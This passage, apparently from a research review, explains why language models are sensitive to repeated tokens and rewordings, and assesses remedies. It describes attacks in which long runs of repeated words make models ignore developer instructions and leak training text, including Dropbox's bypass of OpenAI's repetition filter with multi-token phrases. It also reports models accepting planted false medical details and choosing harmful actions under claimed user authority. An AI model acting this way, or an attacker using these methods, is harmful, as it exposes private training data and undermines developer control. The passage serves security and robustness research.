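Researchers have mostly studied the causes of these two effects separately. They have traced part of the repeated-token effect to one or two neurons in several open models. The explanation for small rewordings is less certain, and rests on a general mathematical description and some measurements of internal states.

### The document-marker conjecture

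Developers usually join many documents into one long training example, with a special token at each boundary. The text on either side of the token is rarely related, so a model learns to ignore everything before it. If users could put this token in a prompt, they might make a chat model ignore its instructions and start a new document. OpenAI's interface doesn't allow this, but Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating one word many times has a similar effect.

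Their evidence includes the behaviour of the instruct model described earlier, which abruptly stopped repeating single-token words after about 250 repeats but kept repeating longer ones. Repeating a two-token word is just as monotonous, so the identical tokens, rather than the task, seem to be the cause. But this result doesn't show that the marker is involved.

For that, they looked inside LLaMA 7B, an open model that also stops repeating after many copies. LLaMA puts a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of a text, and this token plays much the same role as OpenAI's marker. The researchers gave the model one token many times over and compared the last-layer query vector at each position with the one at the beginning-of-sequence token. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

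cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The query vectors of the repeated tokens quickly became similar to that of the beginning-of-sequence token, which did not happen with tokens in ordinary text sampled from the model. Similar internal states lead to similar predictions, so after many repeats the model may predict the kind of text that opens a document.

This is a correlation, and it was found in a different model from ChatGPT, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. LLaMA 7B also printed no training text when it diverged. Nasr and colleagues offered the idea as a suspicion and invited others to test it.

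### How a model creates an attention sink

Because attention weights add up to 1, an attention head (one of the parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer) must put its weight somewhere even if no earlier token is useful. In many models, most of it goes to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that a sink is a harmless place for unneeded weight, and another that the model stores information there for later use.

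On either view, the network has to distinguish the first token from the others, even though the same token can appear anywhere in a text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how LLaMA-2 7B does this.

The process starts in the first attention layer, where a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so heads tend to put weight on other tokens. But the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its weight goes to itself and the layer passes on its value vector unmixed. At later positions, the layer passes on a mixture of value vectors. A single neuron can separate these two kinds of output perfectly.

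In the next layer, two neurons respond to this difference by adding very large values to the internal state of the first token. Attention heads in later layers then put much of their weight on the position with the large values.

A long run of one token triggers the same process. Near the end of the run, almost all the tokens available to attention are copies, and the average of their identical value vectors is that same vector. The first layer's output is therefore nearly the same as for a token on its own, and the same neurons add large values to the repeated tokens. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2, copies of "the" attracted about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

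When Yona and colleagues set the output of these neurons to zero, the large values shrank at both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce them in both places. The researchers found similar neurons in three other models, but the number of repeats needed to create a sink varied widely.

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons identified |
|---|---|---|
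| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

The way the first layer marks the first token was specific to LLaMA-2, so the other three models may do it differently. OpenAI's instruct model stopped repeating after about 250 repeats, fewer than any of these four models needed. It may just be easier to disrupt, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has the same circuit.

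### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also proved a theorem about long runs. Suppose a prompt has k fixed tokens, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of one token. As n grows without limit, the internal state at the last copy approaches the state that the token would have if it were the entire text. For a network with one layer, the difference between the two states is at most

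2 · r · k · e^δ / n

Here r is the length of the longest value vector, and δ limits how much the attention scores can favour some tokens over others. Doubling the number of copies halves the bound. The proof then extends the result through all the layers, much like the proof about repeated claims described earlier.

If all the attention scores are equal, an instruction of k tokens followed by n repeated tokens receives k/(k + n) of the attention. A 20-token instruction receives 29% after 50 repeats, 7% after 250 and 2% after 1,000.

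In real models, attention scores differ between tokens. Suppose an attention head gives each of 20 instruction tokens 20 times as much weight as each copy of the repeated word. With n copies, the instruction's share of the attention is 400/(400 + n), which is 89% at 50 copies, 62% at 250, 29% at 1,000 and 9% at 4,000. Differences in this weighting could be one reason why some models need many more repeats than others.

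The theorem describes an endless run of repeated tokens, but real models can process only a limited number. Yona and colleagues therefore measured the output of LLaMA-2's first layer for a short opening followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The output came close to what the layer produces for the word alone, so the effect appears within a practical length, at least in this layer.

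The theorem supports a slightly different version of the document-marker conjecture. In the limit of many repetitions, the repeated word has the same internal state as the first word of a text, and the instruction no longer affects the prediction. A model that has repeated "poem" often enough would therefore continue as if "poem" were the first word of a document. This might explain why Nasr and colleagues found novels and poems after words connected with literature, but nobody has tested this.

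It might also explain why longer words are stable. Repeating a two-token word alternates between two value vectors, and attention mixes them however long the run is, so the theorem doesn't apply. But alternation can't fully protect against sinks, because Yona and colleagues also created them with sequences of different tokens that the first layer processes similarly.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

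Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) later tested the first part of this explanation more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. The first position in a text is unusual because it often holds the beginning-of-sequence token, has its own position code, and can attend only to itself. The team changed these properties separately in five open models. They counted a position as a sink for a head if it received more than 30% of that head's attention on average.

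Changing the position code of the first token's key had little effect. In Llama-2 7B, the first token was an attention sink for 93% of heads before and after the change. But forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself raised the share of heads for which it was a sink from 1% to 84%. The share rose from almost zero to between 47% and 74% in three other models, and from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

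Kiya and colleagues then gave the models 64 copies of one token, without a beginning-of-sequence token. In Llama-3.2-3B, very large internal values appeared at every position, even though the heads spread their attention over the whole run. When the researchers put one different token near the beginning, the large values appeared only before it. They attribute the large values to an unmixed value vector, which can come from one token attending to itself or from attention spread over many identical tokens.

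The results were similar in two of the other models, but in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B the effect was weaker and depended more on which tokens the researchers used. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, where the internal states of repeated tokens had nearly the same size and variance at every position.

A single different token stopped the effect in a run of 64, yet Yona and colleagues produced the effect after ordinary opening text. The two results are compatible if the heads give much more weight to the different token than to each repeated one. By the same arithmetic as before, about 60 copies would be too few to outweigh it, while many hundreds might be enough.

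Attention sinks probably don't explain every effect of repetition. The decline Wang measured in a later clause appeared with no more than 30 copies of a word, far below the 450 repeats LLaMA-1 needed. In the models that generate text from left to right, adding copies reduced the attention each one received but increased the attention to the whole block. Wang notes a resemblance to sinks without claiming the mechanism is the same.

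### Repairing the circuit

If the sink neurons cause the model to diverge, changing their activity should prevent the divergence. Yona and colleagues wrote a patch that records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and copies that value to the later positions. The first token keeps its sink, which the model may need to produce fluent text.

Across LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, the patch changed scores on five standard benchmarks only slightly, from a loss of 1.83 points to a gain of 0.97. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, which improved slightly on four of the five tests, but Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The patch may therefore slightly reduce performance in some models. Llama-3 was not part of this comparison.

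The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker, because it consists of example outputs. A stronger test would use many different repeated words and count how often each model, original and patched, diverges. Even a patch that always prevented divergence would leave the memorized text in the model.

### Why divergence sometimes produces memorized text

The sink explanation is most convincing for the large internal values and the unusual attention pattern, and less complete for the text that follows. In LLaMA-2, for example, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create a sink. The theorem applies to every token, so these words may need more repeats than the researchers used, or something else in the network may prevent the sink from forming.

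Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a sink leads a model to release training text. Their main example comes from Pythia 12B, whose training set is public. After 50 repeats of "as", the model produced a short explanation of 3D printing. A page in the training data explains the same process in different words. The example doesn't meet the usual standard of a 50-token verbatim match, and a model can explain a common subject without having memorized a page about it. Fifty repeats is also far fewer than any of the four models in the table needed, so the example may not involve a sink.

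Divergence may just make a chat model behave like a base model again, and base models sometimes recite their training data. Sinks would then have no special connection with memorized text. This explanation fits ChatGPT fairly well, since the repeated word closed the gap between its rate of memorized text and the instruct model's.

The idea that divergence simply restores ordinary text generation doesn't fit Llama 2 70B. In tests by Ko and colleagues, the model usually diverged after a repeated word, but it printed training text far less often than it did after Wikipedia snippets. If the idea were right, we would expect the two rates to be closer. The snippets may lead the model towards memorized subjects in a way that a repeated word does not. Without access to ChatGPT's weights, researchers can't determine why its divergent text contained so much more memorized material.

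### Small rewordings as changes in internal state

A paraphrase contains no long run of identical tokens, so its effect needs a different explanation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a continuous function. At any layer, a prompt produces an internal state h, and the rest of the network turns h into a probability for each possible next token y. If two versions of a prompt produce the states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

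log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g describes how quickly the log probability changes as the state moves in each direction. The approximation is good when the two states are close together.

We can apply the expansion to the model's final scores in the earlier invented "yes" or "no" example. The gradient of the log probability of "yes" with respect to its score is 1 − P(yes). When "yes" has a probability of 52.5%, lowering its score by 0.3 should change its log probability by about −0.3 × 0.475 = −0.14. The exact change, from 52.5% to 45.0%, is −0.15. When "yes" starts at 95%, the approximation gives only −0.015. The same drop in score therefore changes the log probability about ten times as much when the answers are nearly tied, which fits the finding by Zhuo and colleagues that models are less sensitive when they give the correct answer a high probability.

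Liu and Chu then use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to set a limit on the change:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ (length of g) × (length of h₁ − h₀)

This limit is approximate because it leaves out the higher-order terms of the expansion. It predicts that outputs will be stable if equivalent prompts produce nearly the same internal state, or if the model's answer hardly depends on the difference between those states.

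The tests used 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 12 templates from Zhuo and colleagues, and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same category moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models are sensitive because the models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them. But they scaled the image vectors to a length of 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 shows that they did not do the same for the language model. Some of the growth in distance may therefore come from longer vectors in later layers,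 not from a greater difference in direction.

A high limit on sensitivity doesn't mean the output will change much. If the state moves at right angles to the gradient, the first-order change in the output is zero however far the state moves. Because the limit describes only how much sensitivity is possible, Liu and Chu needed separate evidence that it is related to observed sensitivity.

### Tests of the Taylor-expansion account

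The first test compared the average limit with the sensitivity measure from Zhuo and colleagues, which counts how often a model is right under one template and wrong under another. Within each model family, models with a higher limit were more sensitive. But each family had only two or three models, so the relationship could easily be a coincidence or a side effect of model size.

In a second test, Liu and Chu ran one version of a prompt but replaced the model's internal state at a chosen layer with the state from a second version. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the result with the normal output for the second version. The table gives the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer for Qwen1.5-4B on a set of school science questions, along with the equivalent probability ratio.

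| Where they replaced the state | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Replacing the internal state from the first version of a prompt with the state from the second reduced the difference in output in every model and dataset tested. This shows that the wording affects the output through the difference in internal states. But almost any explanation would predict the same result, because the later the replacement, the less computation remains in which the first version can influence the output. The test doesn't show why the two states differed.

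Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edits and found that typing errors usually moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by synonym replacements. This order is plausible because a typing error can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. In the main text, they report that shifting the tokens out of alignment moves the state more than replacing individual tokens, but in the appendix they report the opposite in all cases.

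Finally, they estimated how much of the variation in the score of the correct next token came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of the 11 models. Part of the template's effect probably comes from the scoring problem described earlier. Some templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter likely to come next, while others end straight after the last option. With the second kind, a model could give a letter a low score as the next token and still go on to choose the correct option.

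### Templates and internal representations

An experiment with models that play text games gives more direct evidence of how a model represents different versions of a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) described each game situation with four templates. One listed the possible actions, the goal, the observations and the player's inventory on separate lines. The others changed the order, added tags or turned the list into ordinary prose.

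The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the internal representations of these prompts in a household game. They compared different situations in the same template, and the same situation in different templates. The table gives the results before any training on the game.

| Model | Different situations, same template | Same situation, different templates |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.992 | 0.376 |
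| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 0.998 | 0.469 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.995 | 0.552 |

The models grouped prompts by template much more than by content. This is partly unsurprising, because two situations in the same game and template share a lot of text. The average similarity between templates also hides large differences for the 780-million-parameter model, where the standard deviation was 0.46.

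GPT-Neo's representations of all four templates formed separate groups, even though two of the templates contained much the same words in a different order. Layout and order therefore seem to matter as well as vocabulary. Sadrieh describes this result as grouping by shared words instead of meaning, which is a little too specific.

The grouping may contribute to the models' sensitivity. When Aissi and colleagues trained models on one template, the success rate could fall by more than 30% under another. Training on all four templates made the success rates more even but hardly changed the grouping. The researchers then trained models to play with one template while also rewarding similar representations of the same situation across all four. The similarity of representations between templates rose to between 0.81 and 0.94. On a fifth template that none of the models had seen in training, their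 success rates were 76% to 92%, compared with 66% to 80% for models trained in the ordinary way on all four.

This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the representations and the models became more robust. However, the extra training could also have helped in other ways. The models were also small and played simple games, so current chat models may not group prompts as strongly by template.

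Sadrieh's thesis suggests another possible cause in how models learn from several wordings of an instruction. For 57% of the parameters he trained, at least two wordings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their total size. That share is not high, since random directions would produce such conflicts in 75% of parameters with only three wordings. But when he adjusted training to resolve the conflicts, the variation between wordings on individual examples fell by nearly half in models where he trained all the parameters. Learning from different wordings in partly separate ways may therefore make a model more sensitive to them.

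### Whether the two effects share a cause

The effects of repeated tokens and small rewordings both depend on the network computing with the exact tokens in a prompt, with no separate representation of what the user meant. This gives them a common cause, but one they share with nearly everything else a language model does.

Repeated tokens and small rewordings seem to shift the output through different mechanisms. During a long run of one token, the model's internal state approaches the same limit whatever instruction came before, so the model loses information it needs for the task. A small rewording changes the answer because the internal state keeps differences between prompts that mean the same thing, and some of those differences affect the output. In the models studied so far, the repetition effect depends on a few identifiable neurons. No one has found a comparable set for paraphrases,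 and the effect of a wording varies so much between questions that a single circuit seems unlikely to explain it.

Researchers could use the patch from Yona and colleagues to test directly whether the sink neurons cause both effects. They could run a patched and an unpatched model on the same questions under many templates and compare how much the results vary. If the neurons cause both effects, the patched model should be much less sensitive to rewording. The published benchmarks compare average scores before and after the patch, so they don't show whether sensitivity changed. On the present evidence, the two effects have little in common beyond the name "prompt sensitivity", and a repair for one is unlikely to fix the other.

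## Tests of prompt-based remedies

Prompt-based remedies are attractive because anyone can use them. A user can add a sentence and see the effect at once, at almost no cost, whereas retraining needs access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. Some of these fixes help a good deal. For instance, sending the whole prompt twice often improved answers that models gave without reasoning first. Other remedies correct the output or reject certain inputs instead of changing the prompt. Remedies differ in how much of the problem they leave, which also depends on whether the problem is an unstable answer, a wrong answer or leaked training text.

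### Unstable answers

The obvious remedy for a badly worded prompt is to search for better wording, and Sadrieh describes three programs that automate this search. ZOPO uses a statistical model to find good prompts with few queries. COPLE replaces words one at a time, guided by how much each word affects results on a set of practice tasks. BATprompt adds errors to the input and has the model revise the prompt until the prompt works despite them.

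A search can select a prompt that scored highest by chance. In the earlier example of ten equally good templates, the top scorer would average about 77% on 100 questions but only 70% on new ones. With 1,000 questions, the false gain would shrink to about 2 points, but the search would take 10,000 queries.

Even the template that works best on average will be the wrong choice for many questions, because much of the sensitivity depends on the particular question. The search for a template also has to start again for each new task, and often for each new model.

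A user can try several wordings of a prompt and combine the answers. Sadrieh describes Ask Me Anything, a method that turns each input into several questions and combines the replies by weak supervision. This technique estimates how reliable each source is without knowing the correct answers. The combination can outperform a single hand-tuned prompt. Self-consistency, a related method, samples several lines of reasoning from one fixed prompt, which reduces the effect of random sampling but not the effect of the wording.

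A simple vote shows what combining can achieve. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly under any one wording, independently of the others. The probability that most of five wordings give the correct answer is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each wording has a 70% chance of producing the right answer, the vote is right 84% of the time. At 50%, the vote is no better than one wording, and at 30%, it is right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

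Voting over several wordings also removes the smallest share of disagreements on the questions where wording changes the answer most often. If each wording has a 95% chance of producing the right answer and two people use one wording each, only one of them will be right 9.5% of the time. If each takes a vote over five wordings, this falls to 0.2%. When the chance is 70%, voting reduces it only from 42% to 27%, and when the chance is 50%, it stays at 50%.

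The gain in accuracy can also be zero, as it was for Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues. This is an indirect test because they combined the judges' verdicts rather than the answers themselves. Using five wordings also takes five queries, and free-text answers require a way to determine which ones agree.

Calibration keeps the wording and corrects the probabilities. A template may favour one label whatever text it contains. Contextual calibration, as Sadrieh explains, measures this bias by inserting a content-free input such as "N/A", for which the labels ought to be equally likely. In its simplest form, it then divides each probability for a real input by the content-free probability for the same label, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

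calibrated P(y) = [P(y | input) / P(y | "N/A")] / (the sum of the same ratio over all labels)

Suppose a template for classifying reviews gives "N/A" probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes from positive to negative. With two labels, this amounts to moving the threshold for "positive", in this case from 0.5 to 0.7.

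Suppose a second template gives "N/A" 0.4 and 0.6, and gives the same review 0.3 and 0.7. Correcting for this template's bias also gives 0.39 and 0.61, so the two templates agree after calibration. This works because each template shifted the odds by the same factor for the review as for "N/A". Such a bias helps on positive reviews and hurts on negative ones, so calibration may remove some of the interaction between template and example that Sadrieh measured. Calibration can't help if a template leads the model to misread one review.

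The content-free input may also be a poor guide to the model's bias on real inputs. Batch Calibration instead estimates the bias from the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled inputs. However, if 80% of the reviews in the batch really are positive, some of the apparent bias towards "positive" is correct. For multiple-choice questions, PriDe reorders the options in a few samples to estimate how much the model favours a letter such as A, regardless of the answer beside it.

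All these corrections need a fixed list of labels and the model's probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide. Part of what they correct may come from the scoring, as did much of Gemma-2's apparent instability on school science questions. In such cases, letting the model write its answer may work better than calibration.

Prompt search, voting and calibration don't change how the model turns text into scores, so the sensitivity returns as soon as someone stops using them. It can also return while they are still in use, because a calibration correction is specific to one template and one model. If a developer switches from the first review template to the second but keeps the old correction, the probability of "positive" comes out at 0.16 instead of 0.39. The developer has to measure the correction again whenever the template or model changes.

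### Wrong answers

Instructions to check the facts, question the premise or admit doubt are meant to prevent errors. Chen and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 and GPT-4o permission to refuse made a large difference when a request contradicted the models' knowledge of drug names. A harder test is whether a general warning helps when it doesn't identify the false detail in the prompt.

In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested whether a warning in the prompt would make chat models less likely to accept false medical details. They gave several models fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. In a second round, they added one line saying that some of the information might be inaccurate. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that the models routinely explained the invented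 term as if it were real, and the warning cut these errors nearly in half.

According to Medical Economics (2025), the six models accepted the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of the 300 cases without the warning. The warning reduced GPT-4o's rate by more than half, from 53% to 23%. If the overall reduction was slightly less than half, some other models must have improved less.

In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs without a warning, more often than GPT-4o had. A single mitigation prompt reduced this to 7.67%. A newer model may therefore make this error more often without a warning but respond better to one. If the mitigation prompt was a general warning that didn't reveal which detail was false, most of GPT-5's errors came from accepting false details in the prompt, not from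 an inability to identify the invented term.

The preprint *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* tested reminders against unsafe instructions instead of false facts. Models had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions, sometimes after a user had claimed authority or offered to take responsibility. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes the version published in September 2026. In that version, the reminders were instructions to verify any request that conflicted with safety or refer it to someone else, and they helped 19 of the 20 open-weight models.

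| Test | Source | Errors without the remedy | Errors with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planted medical detail | Medical Economics | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5, planted medical detail | Omar and colleagues | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |
| 20 open models, unsafe instructions | *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* | 16.6% | 10.1% | 39% |

The reminder reduced harmful choices more than removing the pressure did. With neutral requests and no reminder, the models chose a harmful action 14.3% to 16.0% of the time, barely below the overall rate of 16.6%. Adding the reminder lowered the rate for neutral requests to between 8.3% and 9.6%. A later paper, *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, cites this work as showing that social pressure raised harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. Those figures match the rates for neutral requests with and without the reminder,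 so the paper seems to attribute the reminder's effect to social pressure.

The experiment produced more than 10 million outputs, so the overall reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. But it used only 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a hospital database, so there were about 150 different starting points. Market Business News reports that in 80.4% of groups of ten matched runs, all ten gave the same type of response. In the rest, the type changed at least once, so a safe answer on one occasion is weak evidence that the reminder will work on the next.

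A warning can also make a model doubt details that are true. The Mount Sinai cases can't measure this effect because every one contained an invented term. Suppose that in practice one patient note in 100 contains a false detail, and that a warning reduces the model's rate of accepting such details from 65% to 8%. In 10,000 notes, the warning would prevent 57 errors. If it also led the model to reject a true detail in 1% of the other 9,900 notes, it would cause 99 new errors. The 1% is hypothetical, but when Sathyanathan and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen 3 8B, the model similarly rejected more false claims and also more true ones.

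Tests of instructions to admit doubt should also count both the errors avoided and the correct answers lost. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. When told to say if it is unsure, it declines to answer 30 questions, including 20 that it would have got wrong. Its errors fall from 30 to 10, but its correct answers fall from 70 to 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and in medicine it may be much worse.

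More specific instructions may do better than a general warning. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested three recent models on decisions that follow an abnormal cervical screening result. All three performed better with prompts that directed them to the clinical guideline. The models that started lower gained more, although the difference in gains was not statistically significant.

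In the same benchmark, the models also checked their answers against a list. This corrected 3 of 36 responses from Gemini 3 Flash and 6 of 36 from DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.3 had no unsafe major errors to correct. No safe answer became unsafe after the check, but with only 36 responses per model, the true rate of such changes could still be around 8%.

Asking a model to reason step by step is an older remedy. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* found that models such as LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B gave false or unsupported content in 38.3% of answers to vague prompts and 18.1% of answers to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The difference probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because a vague prompt may also leave the question unclear. Many current models reason before answering without being asked, so asking may now help less.

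### Leaked text

A developer can use the system prompt to tell a chat model not to reproduce its training text. None of the extraction experiments described here isolates the effect of that instruction. It might help when someone asks for a named song or novel, because the request itself makes it obvious that the instruction applies. It is less likely to help after a long run of repeated tokens, because the theorem from Yona and colleagues implies that any instruction, including one against copying, loses its influence as the run grows.

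Security tests at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, provide some direct evidence that repetition can make models ignore instructions (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*). In April 2023, Dropbox found that repeated characters in a user's text could make these models disregard the developer's instructions. In a later test, GPT-3.5 ignored the first of two questions when a long run of one word separated them.

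OpenAI's successive attempts to block the repetition used in the ChatGPT extraction show how narrow such a block can be. By the time Nasr and colleagues published their preprint in November 2023, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that contained many copies of a single token. Breitenbach and Wood then found that repeating a phrase of more than one token many times still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge, and that some of the resulting text came from the training data.

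Dropbox reported this to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. By 29 January, the filter also rejected repeated phrases. OpenAI confirmed that Dropbox had found extraction vulnerabilities, and the two researchers published their account in March.

OpenAI also added a time limit on its servers. Dropbox had reported that a very short request for endless repetition could keep GPT-4 running for more than ten minutes, which an attacker could use to waste computing power. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug. Developers can also reduce the problem by limiting the length of the output.

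The Dropbox results seem to conflict with those from Nasr and colleagues, who found that longer words did not make ChatGPT diverge. The likely reason is that Nasr and colleagues mostly asked the model to produce the repeated text, whereas Breitenbach and Wood put it in the prompt. When Breitenbach and Wood instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it also kept repeating correctly, for more than 10,700 tokens.

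Breitenbach and Wood's examples of leaked text are convincing, but not all would pass the usual test, which requires a match of at least 50 tokens in a row. GPT-3.5 printed part of a software manual, with matching stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. They describe this as a match of more than 100 sequential tokens, but small differences separate the stretches. GPT-4 printed a passage from the Book of Genesis in some attempts but not all. The passage was close to one published translation but did not match it exactly.

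A wider filter still only looks for repetition, so it can miss the sequences without exact repeats that Yona and colleagues used to create attention sinks. It may also reject harmless inputs, such as a data file with thousands of identical entries, and it leaves the underlying circuit unchanged. Yona and colleagues' neuron patch acts on the circuit itself, but it requires access to the weights.

Another kind of filter checks the model's output. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested a filter that blocked any new token that would complete a string of a set length from the training data. It stopped every exact copy of that length, but the models still produced near copies, sometimes in response to the original prompt and sometimes after a small change in its style. When the filter blocks one token, the model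 can produce a different one and then continue with the same passage.

If a filter blocks matches of 50 tokens, a copy with one changed token in every 50 can pass with 98% of the text intact. The software manual from GPT-3.5 would also have passed, since its longest match was 43 tokens. A shorter limit would catch more copying but also block more ordinary phrases, because short matches are often predictable language.

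### Remedies outside the prompt

Developers who control a model's training can try to make it less sensitive to prompts. The simplest method is to train it on several wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh tested this on four models, training them on 48 datasets and evaluating them on 11 others with different tasks. Each dataset had 4 to 15 instruction templates written by people.

Training on a random mix of the wordings raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on one wording per dataset. It gave the highest average in three of the four models. On new examples from the training datasets, the first few extra wordings helped most. Although random mixing raised scores, it did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

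Sadrieh measured instability as the variance of a model's scores on one example across k templates:

v = (1/k) · Σ (score under template l − mean score)²

If each answer is scored as right or wrong, an example that the model answers correctly under 6 of 12 templates has a variance of 0.25, and one that it answers correctly under 11 of 12 has a variance of 0.08. An example that the model always gets wrong has a variance of zero, the same as one that it always gets right, so Sadrieh averaged only over examples that the model could solve under at least one template.

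Sadrieh's gradient-merging methods reduced this variance by resolving the conflicts between wordings described earlier. If the gradients from three wordings would change one parameter by +4, +2 and −3, ordinary training uses the average, +1. One of his methods, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest changes for each wording. It then determines which direction has the larger total, here the positive one, and averages only the changes in that direction, which gives +3.

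The variance fell by nearly half in the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained in full. The smaller model also became more accurate, but the larger one lost some accuracy. The methods had no such advantage in two models with 8 billion parameters, which he trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones. Sadrieh suggests this is because LoRA updates can't be combined parameter by parameter in the same way, though the two pairs of models also differ in size.

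Gradient merging made answers more consistent without making them reliably correct. Sadrieh examined six examples that had been especially unstable in Llama 3.2 1B. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Across the training methods he compared, the gap between the best and worst template was still 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

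Training with several templates also took six to ten hours per run, on one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the large ones. Gradient merging needs extra memory to store a separate gradient for each wording. These requirements are modest for a company that trains models, but the training is no help to a doctor using a commercial chatbot, who can add a warning to the prompt in a few seconds.

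Deduplication is the usual training remedy for leaked text. It removes repeated material from the training data, because models memorize repeated text more readily. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia 1.4B trained with and without it. Deduplication lowered the estimated number of distinct memorized sequences from 4.37 million to 4.15 million, a reduction of 5%. The effect may be small partly because removing duplicate documents doesn't remove a licence or quotation that appears inside many otherwise different documents. These estimates are uncertain, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller.
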